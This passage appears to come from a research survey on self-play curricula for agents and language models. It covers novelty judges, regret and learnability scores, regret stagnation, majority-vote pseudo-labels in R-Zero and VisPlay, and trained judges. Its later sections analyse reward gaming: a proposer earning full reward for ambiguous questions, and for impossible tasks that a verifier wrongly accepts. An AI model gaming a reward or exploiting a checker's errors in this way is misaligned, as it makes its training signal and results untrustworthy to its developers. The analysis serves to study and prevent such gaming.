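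But tasks can be new and learnable without being worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. They argue that an agent can exploit any formula for novelty by producing endless variations that satisfy it. They instead propose using a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, since it was trained on a great deal of what people write about their interests.

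They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring variants, such as collecting wood seven times, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A curriculum based on learning progress selected the tasks to practise. They gave GPT-3 a description of the game and a list of tasks the agent could already do, and used it to classify the other tasks as interesting or boring. The system multiplied the chance of practising a task classified as boring by 0.001.

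| How the system chose tasks | All tasks learned, of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The figures are medians over ten runs. The agents guided by GPT-3 also learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the same method with GPT-4 as judge raised the number of tasks learned from 4 to 8.

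In both environments, the language model did almost as well as a hand-built judge based on which tasks the researchers considered interesting. It also handled boring tasks that were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which a penalty on similar wording can miss. But the researchers had added these kinds of boring task themselves and put examples of good judgements in the prompt. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can recognise known kinds of repetition than that it can tell which tasks will be useful later.

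In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also wrote new tasks, based on lists of what the agent could and couldn't yet do. Agents learned more tasks this way than with randomly generated ones. But most of the random tasks were too difficult, so the advantage may come from GPT-4 choosing feasible tasks as much as from it choosing interesting ones.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adapted the idea to a growing archive of environments written as code. The archive soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the task generator receives only a few related entries. After it writes a new task, the system retrieves the most similar tasks from the archive, and a language model judges whether the new one is interestingly different. R-Diverse's GPT-4o check works similarly, but Li and colleagues used it only to measure repetition. If its verdicts became part of the reward, the proposer would also be rewarded for questions that GPT-4o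 wrongly labels as new.

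## Whether a proposer can tell difficulty from chance

A solver may fail a task half the time because it lacks skill, because the outcome is random, or because the task hides information it needs. Practice helps only in the first case. If the proposer is rewarded equally for all three, the solver can spend most of its training on tasks where it can only guess. A coin flip and a pair of identical-looking levels show which scores reward failures that practice can't fix.

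### Guessing a fair coin

If a correct guess at a fair coin flip earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the learnability score, p(1 − p), stays at its maximum of 0.25 however long the solver trains.

Measuring success rates more accurately doesn't help a proposer tell difficulty from chance. In *GenEnv* (2025), a language model simulates environments for an agent and receives a reward of exp(−β(p̂ − α)²), where p̂ is the agent's measured success rate, α is a target and β sets how sharply the reward falls as p̂ moves away from α. *GenEnv* proves that the reward ranks two tasks correctly if both measured rates are close enough to the true ones. But with a target of one half, a task decided by a coin flip earns the full reward when its success rate is measured perfectly.

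True regret on the coin is zero, as it should be, because the solver already averages 0.5 and no policy can do better. An estimate of regret may be wrong, however. Monette and colleagues estimate regret as the highest return that any attempt could produce minus the average return, which on the coin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for a learnable task that the solver gets right half the time. Tzannetos and colleagues' general score, p(p* − p), would be zero if p* were set to the coin's true ceiling of 0.5, but not under the usual assumption that p* is 1.

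Average learning progress on a coin-guessing task is zero, but a single measurement can show a gain by luck. Suppose a system tests the solver with eight guesses before training and eight afterwards. About one time in a hundred, the second test will have at least five more correct guesses than the first. A system that scores many such tasks and keeps those with the largest gains will therefore select some of them.

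A verifier that makes random mistakes adds chance to every task. If it reverses each mark with probability δ, the measured success rate is

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.2, an impossible task appears to have a 20% success rate and a mastered one 80%, so both have a learnability score of 0.16 instead of 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO training under this kind of noise, in which learning slows as δ rises and stops at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, every task has a measured success rate of 50% and therefore the highest possible learnability score, even though the solver can learn nothing.

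### Two levels that look the same

Suppose the solver stands at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and must turn left or right. The goal is on the left in one level and on the right in the other, but the two levels look identical to the solver. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns 0, so the best policy for each level alone earns 1. If the solver turns left with probability a, its regret is 1 − a on the left level and a on the right one. The average regret is 0.5 for any value of a, so training can't reduce it.

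The coin flip becomes the same problem if the level includes the random seed that determines the result. Heads and tails are then separate levels, each with a best return of 1, so true regret is no longer zero. A self-play system can also create such a pair by accident. If a coin-flip program passes a two-run check twice, it may enter the training data once with heads as the answer and once with tails.

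The table assumes that the solver succeeds half the time on every task.

| Score | Learnable task | Coin flip | Each twin level |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest return minus average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average learning progress | positive | 0 | 0 if tested on both levels together |

The condition in the last cell is important because practicing only on the left level can raise the solver's success there from 50% to 100%, which looks like rapid progress, while its success on the right level falls to 0%.

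Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, split the average regret on a mix of levels into two parts:

regret = (best average return of any single policy − solver's average return) + irreducible regret

For an ordinary maze that the solver hasn't mastered, all the regret is in the first part, which training can remove. For an equal mix of the twins, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.5. A proposer rewarded for regret is rewarded for the sum of the two parts, so its reward doesn't favor the part that training can remove.

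*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden information causes no irreducible regret if one action is best in every state that fits what the agent has observed. For example, two mazes that differ only behind a distant wall may have the same best route.

### How regret brings learning to a halt

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) combines T-mazes with ordinary mazes. The T-mazes give a reward of 1 for the right turn and −1 for the wrong one, so a solver that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1. The ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so even a solver that never reaches the goal has a regret of no more than 0.9. A proposer that maximises regret will therefore choose only T-mazes, and the solver will get no practice on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

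Training has succeeded by its own standard, because no policy has a lower maximum regret. The theorem that minimax-regret policies succeed on every solvable level doesn't apply, since it assumes that a single policy can do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show a weaker guarantee, under which the solver's average return in deployment can fall short of the best possible by up to the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst mix of levels and that of the levels it encounters there. For a solver deployed in ordinary mazes, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. This is more than the highest return possible in a maze, so even a solver that never finishes one would satisfy the guarantee.

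If the T-mazes gave a reward of 1 or 0 instead, their irreducible regret would be 0.5. The proposer would then choose ordinary mazes at first, but would stop choosing them once the solver's regret on them fell below 0.5.

### Refining the objective

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which continues training after this point. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy and the levels the proposer uses against it. The next round sets those levels aside and minimises the largest regret on the rest. This round may change the policy's behaviour only after a sequence of observations and actions that can't occur on the levels already set aside. The rounds continue until they have covered every level.

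In the example, the first round fixes how the solver guesses in T-mazes, and the second teaches it ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that a new round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining ones. The resulting policy may still not be the best possible for the remaining levels, because some of them may begin with the same observations as an earlier level.

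Recalculating the minimax-regret policy after every observation would be simpler, but it can lead to much higher regret. Suppose an agent must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, and a signal identifies the correct level 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average, so regret is $2 in either level. If the agent recalculates after seeing the signal, it ignores the signal's reliability and treats both levels as possible. It then minimizes its worst-case regret by betting on each level half the time, which earns nothing on average and raises the regret to $100.

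Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates the refined objective as follows.

1. Run Robust PLR for a fixed number of iterations, storing the levels with the highest regret in a buffer.
2. Start a second buffer. After the agent attempts a newly generated level, repeat its actions on the levels in the first buffer and compare what it would have observed.
3. Reject the new level if its observations match those of a stored level from start to finish. Otherwise admit it if its regret is high enough.
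4. Train on the second buffer, but update the policy only on the parts of each attempt that the agent could distinguish from earlier levels.
5. After the same number of iterations, start another buffer and compare new levels with all the earlier ones. The maze experiments used four buffers, and the lever and robot experiments two.

### What ReMiDi achieved

Beukman and colleagues gave both ReMiDi and Robust PLR accurate regret scores wherever they could calculate them. In the maze test, half of all generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR soon trained on almost nothing else and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to other levels and solved more of the test mazes. In another test, the agent could see nothing in half the levels. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on these but still learned to solve many test mazes, so training on levels with irreducible regret isn't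 always worthless.

The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. Some levels show the agent the correct lever, while others hide it and multiply the reward by ten. Random guessing on a hidden level leaves a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 on a visible level. Agents trained with Robust PLR and ReMiDi both chose correctly about 1 time in 64 on the hidden levels, which is the best possible rate. The ReMiDi agent was always right on the visible levels, but the Robust PLR agent failed on them because it had hardly practised reading the answer.

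Learnability would be less misleading here than on a coin flip. Guessing among 64 levers gives a score of only 0.015, so the visible levels would score higher than the hidden ones as soon as the solver began to learn the visible ones. Chance distorts scores based on success rates most when the odds are close to even.

The robot experiments mixed walking tasks with levels that required an arbitrary hidden action and gave a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the return on undisturbed walking after training, averaged over ten runs.

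| Robot | Robust PLR | Lowest-return levels | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. They compared ReMiDi only with Robust PLR and a method that selects the levels with the lowest returns. A solver trained on random levels would have spent half its time on ordinary mazes, so it might also have avoided stagnation.

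In theory, ReMiDi has to solve a series of games, possibly as many as there are levels, and each must reach equilibrium before the next begins. In practice, it stops each round after a fixed time. It also needs a way to determine which observations are possible on earlier levels. Repeating the agent's actions works in a deterministic simulator, but in a random environment, either the level would have to include the seed or the method would need a learned model of what the agent might observe. Comparing observations could also be hard to apply to language models, since a reworded coin-flip question would count as distinguishable from the original.

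### Later work

Monette and colleagues cite stagnation as one reason to look for alternatives to regret. For example, if a solver's return can't exceed 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, its regret never falls below 0.3. But their generalised learnability score is meant for deterministic environments, so it doesn't address tasks decided by chance, such as a coin flip. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues but don't test one.

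Other recent work still uses the vulnerable definitions. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) measures regret against the best policy for each level, which gives the twin levels a high score. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) calculates p(1 − p) from the number of successes. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) does the same for questions put to language models.

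A closer estimate of regret won't necessarily help a proposer tell difficulty from chance. Cho and colleagues prove that adding prediction error, with the right weight, tightens the worst-case bound on how far their regret estimate can be from the true value. But the prediction error term could keep drawing the solver back to levels with random events, as in the noisy-television problem.

### Learning the wrong odds

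Selecting levels by difficulty can do harm even if every level is worth practising, because it also changes how often chance events occur in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) describe this effect in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* and call it curriculum-induced covariate shift.

In one of their tests, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The level determines which fruit is correct, but the agent can't see this. A correct apple pays 3 and a correct banana pays 10. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so the average returns are

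always apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1
always banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

The banana is the better choice. But an agent that always eats it has no regret on banana levels and a regret of 3 on apple levels, so a curriculum based on regret will favour apple levels. If their share rises to 80%, the averages become 2.4 for the apple and 2.0 for the banana. The agent switches to apples, and outside training it earns 2.1 instead of 3.0. It now has a regret of 10 on banana levels, which pushes the curriculum back towards them.

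In the experiment, Robust PLR showed this oscillation, repeatedly switching the correct fruit, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on random levels reached an average return of only about 1.0 because they struggled to cross the rooms. Agents did best when the curriculum chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its true odds.

Scoring levels by learnability, p(1 − p), wouldn't cause the same shift in this simple choice. If the agent eats the apple with probability a, its success rates on the two kinds of level are a and 1 − a, so both kinds get the same score. Learnability scoring could still change the odds of events that affect difficulty, such as ice on a road. Over-sampling doesn't cause this harm if the agent can tell from its observations which case it is in.

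If every chance event keeps its true odds, the agent gets little practice with rare dangers, such as invisible ice on a road. Jiang and colleagues therefore designed Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), which separates the situations an agent reaches from the consequences it learns from.

1. The curriculum selects a track, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. The agent drives and chooses an action based on what it has observed so far.
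3. A belief model uses those observations and the true odds of ice to draw a plausible set of hidden conditions.
4. A second simulator applies the action under those conditions, and the agent trains on the result.

In the test, the share of icy track varied by level and averaged about 6%. The table gives returns on Formula 1 tracks. "True odds" refers to a curriculum that chooses only the shape of the track.

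| Ice on test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR | True odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR lost almost no performance under usual conditions and did best on icy tracks. Jiang and colleagues had warned that a curriculum might expose an agent to too much ice and make it overcautious. Robust PLR instead exposed its agents to too little, probably because dry tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret. The direction of the shift can therefore be hard to predict.

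The method requires knowing the true odds and having a simulator that can return to any state. The curriculum must also include every condition the agent may meet later. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising proposer can violate this last requirement by choosing only levels with irreducible regret.

SAMPLR and ReMiDi therefore solve separate problems. Suppose the goal in a T-maze is on the left 90% of the time. Always turning left succeeds 90% of the time, but a minimax-regret solver doesn't take these odds into account. It turns each way equally often and succeeds only half the time. ReMiDi preserves that behaviour while training the solver on other levels.

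### An experiment to separate the signals

The closest existing comparison is in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026). An agent chose which of four groups of images a classifier would train on. The labels in the four groups were redrawn at random every time from one, two, three and four classes respectively, so 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels were unpredictable. Blad and colleagues compared six ways of choosing, with 20 runs each.

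When an agent choosing a classifier's training data was rewarded for prediction error, it concentrated on the noisiest group, and the classifier's loss over the whole of training was 23% higher than with random choices. Rewarding changes in each group's loss avoided this, though the agent's choices were unstable. A third reward, proposed in the same study, also avoided it. This reward measures how strongly an image's gradient affects the parameters that recent training has been changing. Random labels push those parameters in inconsistent directions, so their effects largely cancel out. The last two rewards stopped the agent from favouring noise, but neither made it favour the learnable group or beat choosing at random.

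In a second test, agents had to cross up to six rooms with only a partial view. Prediction error kept rewarding them for turning around, because each turn revealed something they couldn't predict. In the largest maze, this reward was hardly better than none, while agents with the new score still reached the goal. The study didn't test regret or p(1 − p), so it doesn't settle the main dispute.

A comparison could start with learnable tasks, coin flips and twin levels on which the solver succeeds half the time. Researchers would vary the share of chance-based tasks from 0% to 75% and select tasks by true regret, estimated regret, p(1 − p), learning progress or at random. Each method would have the same computing budget, including the computation used for measurement. By the calculations above, selecting by estimated regret or p(1 − p) should favour both coin flips and twins, while selecting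 by true regret should avoid the coin flips but not the twins. Selecting by learning progress should avoid both if researchers measure it over enough attempts and test the twins together.

The main result should be the solver's success on new learnable tasks. A separate test with chance events at their natural odds would show whether selection had taught the solver the wrong odds. Repeating the experiment with guesses among 64 options would test whether learnability fails mainly at even odds. The researchers could also use each score to train a proposer that writes its own tasks, and count the gambles it writes as training continues.

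## Whether agreement among answers can replace correct labels

Python can check programs and Lean can check proofs, but no program can check an answer to a new word problem that nobody has solved. Many self-play systems therefore have the solver answer each question several times and use its most common answer as a pseudo-label.

Researchers disagree about whether voting can work in a system that also searches for difficult questions, because the solver is most likely to get those wrong.

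### How R-Zero labels its questions

The best-known system of this kind is R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model, and one round goes as follows.

1. The proposer writes maths questions. The solver, which doesn't train at this stage, answers each one ten times.
2. A program calculates the agreement share, s, which is the fraction of answers that match the most common one. If six answers are 12, three are 14 and one is 9, s is 0.6.
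3. The proposer earns 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition. This is the same as 2 × min(s, 1 − s), so a share of 0.6 earns 0.8 and a share of 0.5 earns the maximum of 1.
4. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each ten times. A question enters the training data only if the most common answer appears three to seven times.
5. That answer becomes the label. The solver trains by GRPO and earns 1 for each new attempt that matches the label and 0 for any other.

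The paper calls s the solver's "empirical accuracy", but s measures how consistent the solver's answers are. It equals the success rate only when the most common answer is correct.

### When voting works

Suppose the solver answers a question nine times and the most common answer becomes the label. The chance that the label is right depends on how likely each answer is to be right and on whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

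| Chance that each answer is right | Vote is right, one common wrong answer | Vote is right, all wrong answers different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 56% |

If the wrong answers are all the same, the right answer needs at least five votes to win. In that case, if each answer has a 0.4 chance of being correct, the vote does worse than a single answer, and adding votes makes the wrong label more likely. If the wrong answers are all different, two matching correct answers are enough. Voting therefore works well against scattered slips, such as arithmetic errors, but poorly against a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer each time.

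### What the reward favours

R-Zero's reward depends only on the share of the most common answer, which leads to some odd results.

| How ten answers divide | s | Proposer's reward | Enters the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 5 the same, 5 all different | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| All different | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |

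When two answers get five votes each, the votes give no reason to choose one over the other as the label. The label is much more likely to be right when five answers agree and the other five are all different, but the proposer earns the full reward in both cases. A question with two possible readings could keep dividing the votes evenly, so the proposer could earn this reward without finding anything the solver can learn.

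Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also controls quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or has no answer. Removing the filter lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score from 49.07 to 47.35 and its average general reasoning score from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the untrained model's 26.34. But this test removed both of the filter's limits at once, and they have opposite effects on label quality. The lower limit excludes questions with doubtful labels, while the upper limit excludes questions on which eight or more answers agree, where the vote is usually most reliable.

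### How accurate the labels were

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems whose labels became less accurate during training. In R-Zero, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. In VisPlay, which uses almost the same method for questions about images, it fell from 72% to 61%.

The original papers give the same figures, but both judged correctness by another model's answers. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions per round and assumed that GPT-4o was always right. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a different model to estimate the accuracy of labels for questions about 200 images. At these sample sizes, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either fall. But some of the decline could come from the marking models making more mistakes on later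 questions.

Both papers attribute the decline to harder questions. Their results also let readers compare the accuracy of each round's labels with the accuracy of single answers from the solver that voted on them.

| System and round | Single answers correct | Majority labels correct | Gain from voting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 1 | 48.0% | 79% | 31 |
| R-Zero, 2 | 53.0% | 69% | 16 |
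| R-Zero, 3 | 45.0% | 63% | 18 |
| VisPlay, 1 | 39.0% | 72% | 33 |
| VisPlay, 2 | 42.5% | 65% | 22.5 |
| VisPlay, 3 | 41.5% | 61% | 19.5 |

In the first round, the majority answer was far more accurate than a single answer, which suggests that many of the wrong answers differed from one another. By the third round, single answers were about as accurate as before, but voting helped much less. Training on majority answers may have made the solver's mistakes more alike, which would make voting less effective. Neither paper tested this, and a change in the kind of question could have the same effect.

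### Why solvers improve anyway

In defence of voting, scores rose while the labels were getting worse. R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by about 6.5 points on maths in three rounds. It also improved two models from another family, OctoThinker-3B by 2.7 points and OctoThinker-8B by 2.1 points.

The abstract reports a 7.54-point gain on general reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the paper's table shows a gain of 4.81 points. The larger figure matches the gain in an average on Huang and colleagues' project page. That average includes the maths score and uses a lower starting score for one of the general tests.

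Training on majority labels can raise accuracy even when many of them are wrong. Suppose a solver faces ten questions. It gets each of the first six right 70% of the time and each of the other four right 30% of the time, always making the same mistake when it fails. Its average accuracy is

(6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 54%

If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, it gets the first six questions right and the other four wrong, and its accuracy rises to 60%. The model has only become more consistent, and it can no longer solve the four questions that it used to get right sometimes. Its accuracy can exceed 60% only if what it learns from the six correctly labelled questions helps it with the other four.

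Comparisons with human labels help show how useful pseudo-labels are. Huang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on a labelled set of MATH problems and report an average of 48.99, almost equal to R-Zero's 49.07. (The individual scores in another of their tables average 50.6 for human labels.) The best result, 51.34, came from training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems, so self-labelled training had taught the model something the labelled set did not.

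VisPlay's evidence is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports higher averages over seven tests for all three trained models, but several of these averages don't match the individual scores. For MiMo-VL-7B, the reported average rises from 43.56 to 45.69, while a plain average of the seven scores falls from 52.4 to 51.3. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one yes-or-no test of visual illusions and hallucinations accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

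Heakl and colleagues later ran VisPlay on newer models. It raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score by 0.26 points, lowered the 4-billion model's by 0.23 and raised the 8-billion model's by 0.21. They were comparing VisPlay with their own method, and the newer models may have had less room to improve, but the result casts doubt on how well the original improvement carries over.

### How many wrong labels a solver can tolerate

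There is no single threshold, partly because wrong labels can be random or systematic. Random errors, like those in the simplified model of GRPO described earlier, partly cancel out, because a verifier that wrongly rejects a method on one problem may accept it on the next. But a majority vote tends to repeat the solver's mistake on every similar problem, so the errors add up.

On a fixed set of problems, pseudo-labels can match or beat true labels, as the abstract of *Co-rewarding* reports for its method in several cases. One version of the method takes its labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the solver, so a sudden shift in the solver's answers doesn't immediately change the labels. Simple voting may fail even on fixed problems if training runs longer. Heakl and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shafayat and colleagues in which rewarding majority answers eventually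 led the model to favour confident but wrong answers, and training collapsed.

Experiments by Heakl and colleagues suggest that even a fairly small share of wrong labels can do harm. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision model on four sets of generated questions and checked a sample of the answers by hand.

| Correct answers in the training data | Solver's average score |
|---|---|
| 86.8% | 58.0 |
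| 91.0% | 61.5 |
| 94.0% | 62.0 |
| 96.1% | 62.4 |

The model scored 59.2 before training, so training on the set with 13% wrong answers made it worse, whereas R-Zero's solvers improved with 21% to 37% of answers wrong. The experiments used different models and subjects, and the four sets contained different questions, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. The accuracy figures come from samples of 150, which are too small to distinguish 94.0% from 96.1%.

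In a self-play loop, a wrong label also affects which questions come next. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers to a question give the same wrong result. The proposer receives a reward of 0.8, and the solver trains on the wrong answer. If nine of ten answers then give that result, the reward falls to 0.2 and the filter rejects any similar question. The proposer moves on to other questions, and the solver appears to have mastered a skill it gets wrong. In a fixed dataset, the question would remain, and a later version of the solver might produce a different majority answer.

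This could explain why a loop would tolerate fewer errors than a fixed set, but the evidence so far doesn't isolate the effect. That includes the collapses that Pu and colleagues saw without a validity gate. A direct test would introduce the same errors into two runs and freeze the proposer in only one.

### Computing the answer from a checked record

Heakl and colleagues replace the vote with a program, even though their questions are about pictures. Their system, VQS, works as follows.

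1. A model called the parser turns an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions, or a table of the values in a chart.
2. A fixed program reads the record, writes a question and computes the answer. To ask how many mugs are in a photo, for example, it selects the mugs in the record and counts them.
3. The parser also acts as a checker and answers yes or no to each fact that the program used. A single "no" removes the question.
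4. The system discards questions that the model can usually answer without seeing the image, and those that the solver gets right in all or none of eight attempts.

The checker and the parser are the same model, so they could make the same mistakes. But confirming a single fact, such as that a mug is blue, is easier than answering a question that depends on several such facts. The system also uses the checker to train the parser. For each image, the parser writes four records, and if one has clearly more confirmed facts than the average of the four, the parser trains on it.

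Human raters compared three sources of answers for the same 500 questions. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Heakl and colleagues report.

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with checks | 380 | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |
| Majority of five answers | 460 | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model acting as judge | 454 | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |

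All three sources produced about the same number of right answers. The advantage of VQS is that it let in far fewer wrong ones.

After one round, the average score across ten tests rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points for models of three sizes, while the best competing method gained about 1 point or less. The smallest model's gain grew from 3.18 points after one round to 3.84 after three, with no sign of the decline seen in R-Zero.

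However, people have to write the programs. VQS uses 70 families of question templates, and its gain fell from 3.18 points to 1.9 with only ten of them. When a model wrote the questions and programs instead, only 85.3% of the questions matched what the program computed, and the solver scored a point lower. The method also needs material that fits into a record, which rules out most essays and open-ended arguments.

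### Training a judge

Majority voting doesn't work for essays, because good essays differ from one another and no answer has a majority. Some systems therefore train a third model, a judge, to score the solver's answers.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores questions and answers according to written criteria. Half the solver's reward is the judge's score for its answer, and the other half is for correct formatting. The proposer's reward is the average of the question's scores for quality, difficulty (1 minus the average score of the solver's answers) and formatting.

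This average can reward the proposer more for an unsolvable question than for a clear one. Suppose the judge correctly gives an unsolvable question 0.2 for quality and the solver's attempts at it 0.1. With perfect formatting, the proposer's reward is (0.2 + (1 − 0.1) + 1)/3 = 0.70. For a clear question with a quality of 0.9 and a solver score of 0.9, the reward is (0.9 + (1 − 0.9) + 1)/3 = 0.67. A filter keeps the unsolvable question out of the solver's practice because its quality is below 0.7, but the proposer still learns from the reward.

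The judge earns a reward only for writing its score in the right format, not for scoring accurately. Because all three roles share the same parameters, training the other two can also change how it scores. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the judge was useful enough for some learning, but the result doesn't show that its judgements improved.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the judge on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the other, the proposer breaks the task into smaller parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer should be better than the solver's direct attempt. The system doesn't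 use the judge's scores to decide which answer counts as better, so the judge isn't trained on its own preferences.

Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check how often the answer labelled better was in fact better. The solver's answer beat the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. Combined answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half until the fourth, so by this measure most labels marking them as better were wrong in the first three rounds. They later won about 70% to 80%. The two kinds of pair complement each other over a long run, though a system that added combined answers only from the fourth round might do better.

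The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The open-ended tests include creative writing and general requests.

| Method | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. When the judge was frozen, the solver improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that a fixed judge eventually can't tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones.

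However, the version with a frozen judge already accounts for about two thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero on the checkable tests and nearly half on the open-ended ones. That judge was an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of the solver, and its developers had trained it on a large collection of preference data. J-Zero therefore starts with outside information about what makes a good answer, although the paper's title says "from Zero Data". About two thirds of the gain on open-ended tests comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model grades the answers and may reward some of the same qualities as the judge.

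### Adding labelled problems

A small amount of labelled data could make voting more reliable. In the earlier example with one common wrong answer, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the accuracy of the label from 27% to 73%. Training on easy problems with known answers might therefore help most if it comes before the solver starts voting and raises the solver's chance of a correct answer above 0.5 on many questions.

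Throughout training, Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, uses some problems written by people. The proposer sees a few of them before it writes its own, and the solver practises on problems of medium difficulty from both sources. This gives the solver some problems whose correct answers aren't decided by a vote among its own attempts.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar mixture by adding labelled MATH problems to R-Zero's data. The mixture's individual maths scores average 51.0, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero alone and 50.6 for labelled problems alone. They got slightly better results by running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems. The labelled problems may then correct some of the mistakes that voting reinforced, but by that point those mistakes may already have influenced the questions the proposer wrote.

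## Whether proposers learn to game a difficulty reward

In R-Zero, an ambiguous question can earn the proposer the full reward if the solver's answers split between two readings. Rewards based on correct labels have a similar weakness because they depend on how often the solver succeeds, and a task can have an ideal success rate without being good practice.

A proposer games its reward when designers reward a reasonable stand-in for useful practice, such as intermediate difficulty, and training finds tasks that score well without being useful. This differs from choosing the wrong objective, as happened with the adversary that built sealed mazes. That adversary maximised exactly what its designers rewarded, and the remedy was to reward something else. The proposer need not intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more common whatever the reason for the score.

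### A checker that is wrong 2% of the time

The simplest way to earn an undeserved reward is through a verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. Task A, the impossible one, should earn nothing under Zhao and colleagues' reward, which is 1 − p except that it is 0 when all attempts fail or all succeed. But the chance of at least one false success in eight attempts is

1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 15%

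Usually just one attempt passes, which gives a measured success rate of 1/8 and a proposer reward of 0.875, the maximum possible with eight attempts. Task A's average reward over all samples is about 0.13, well below Task B's 0.58 but above the 0.10 for a valid task that the solver gets right 90% of the time.

Training can also lead the proposer to the kinds of impossible task on which the verifier errs most.

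| Wrong answers accepted | Samples of eight with a false success | Average reward for an impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 91% | 0.65 |

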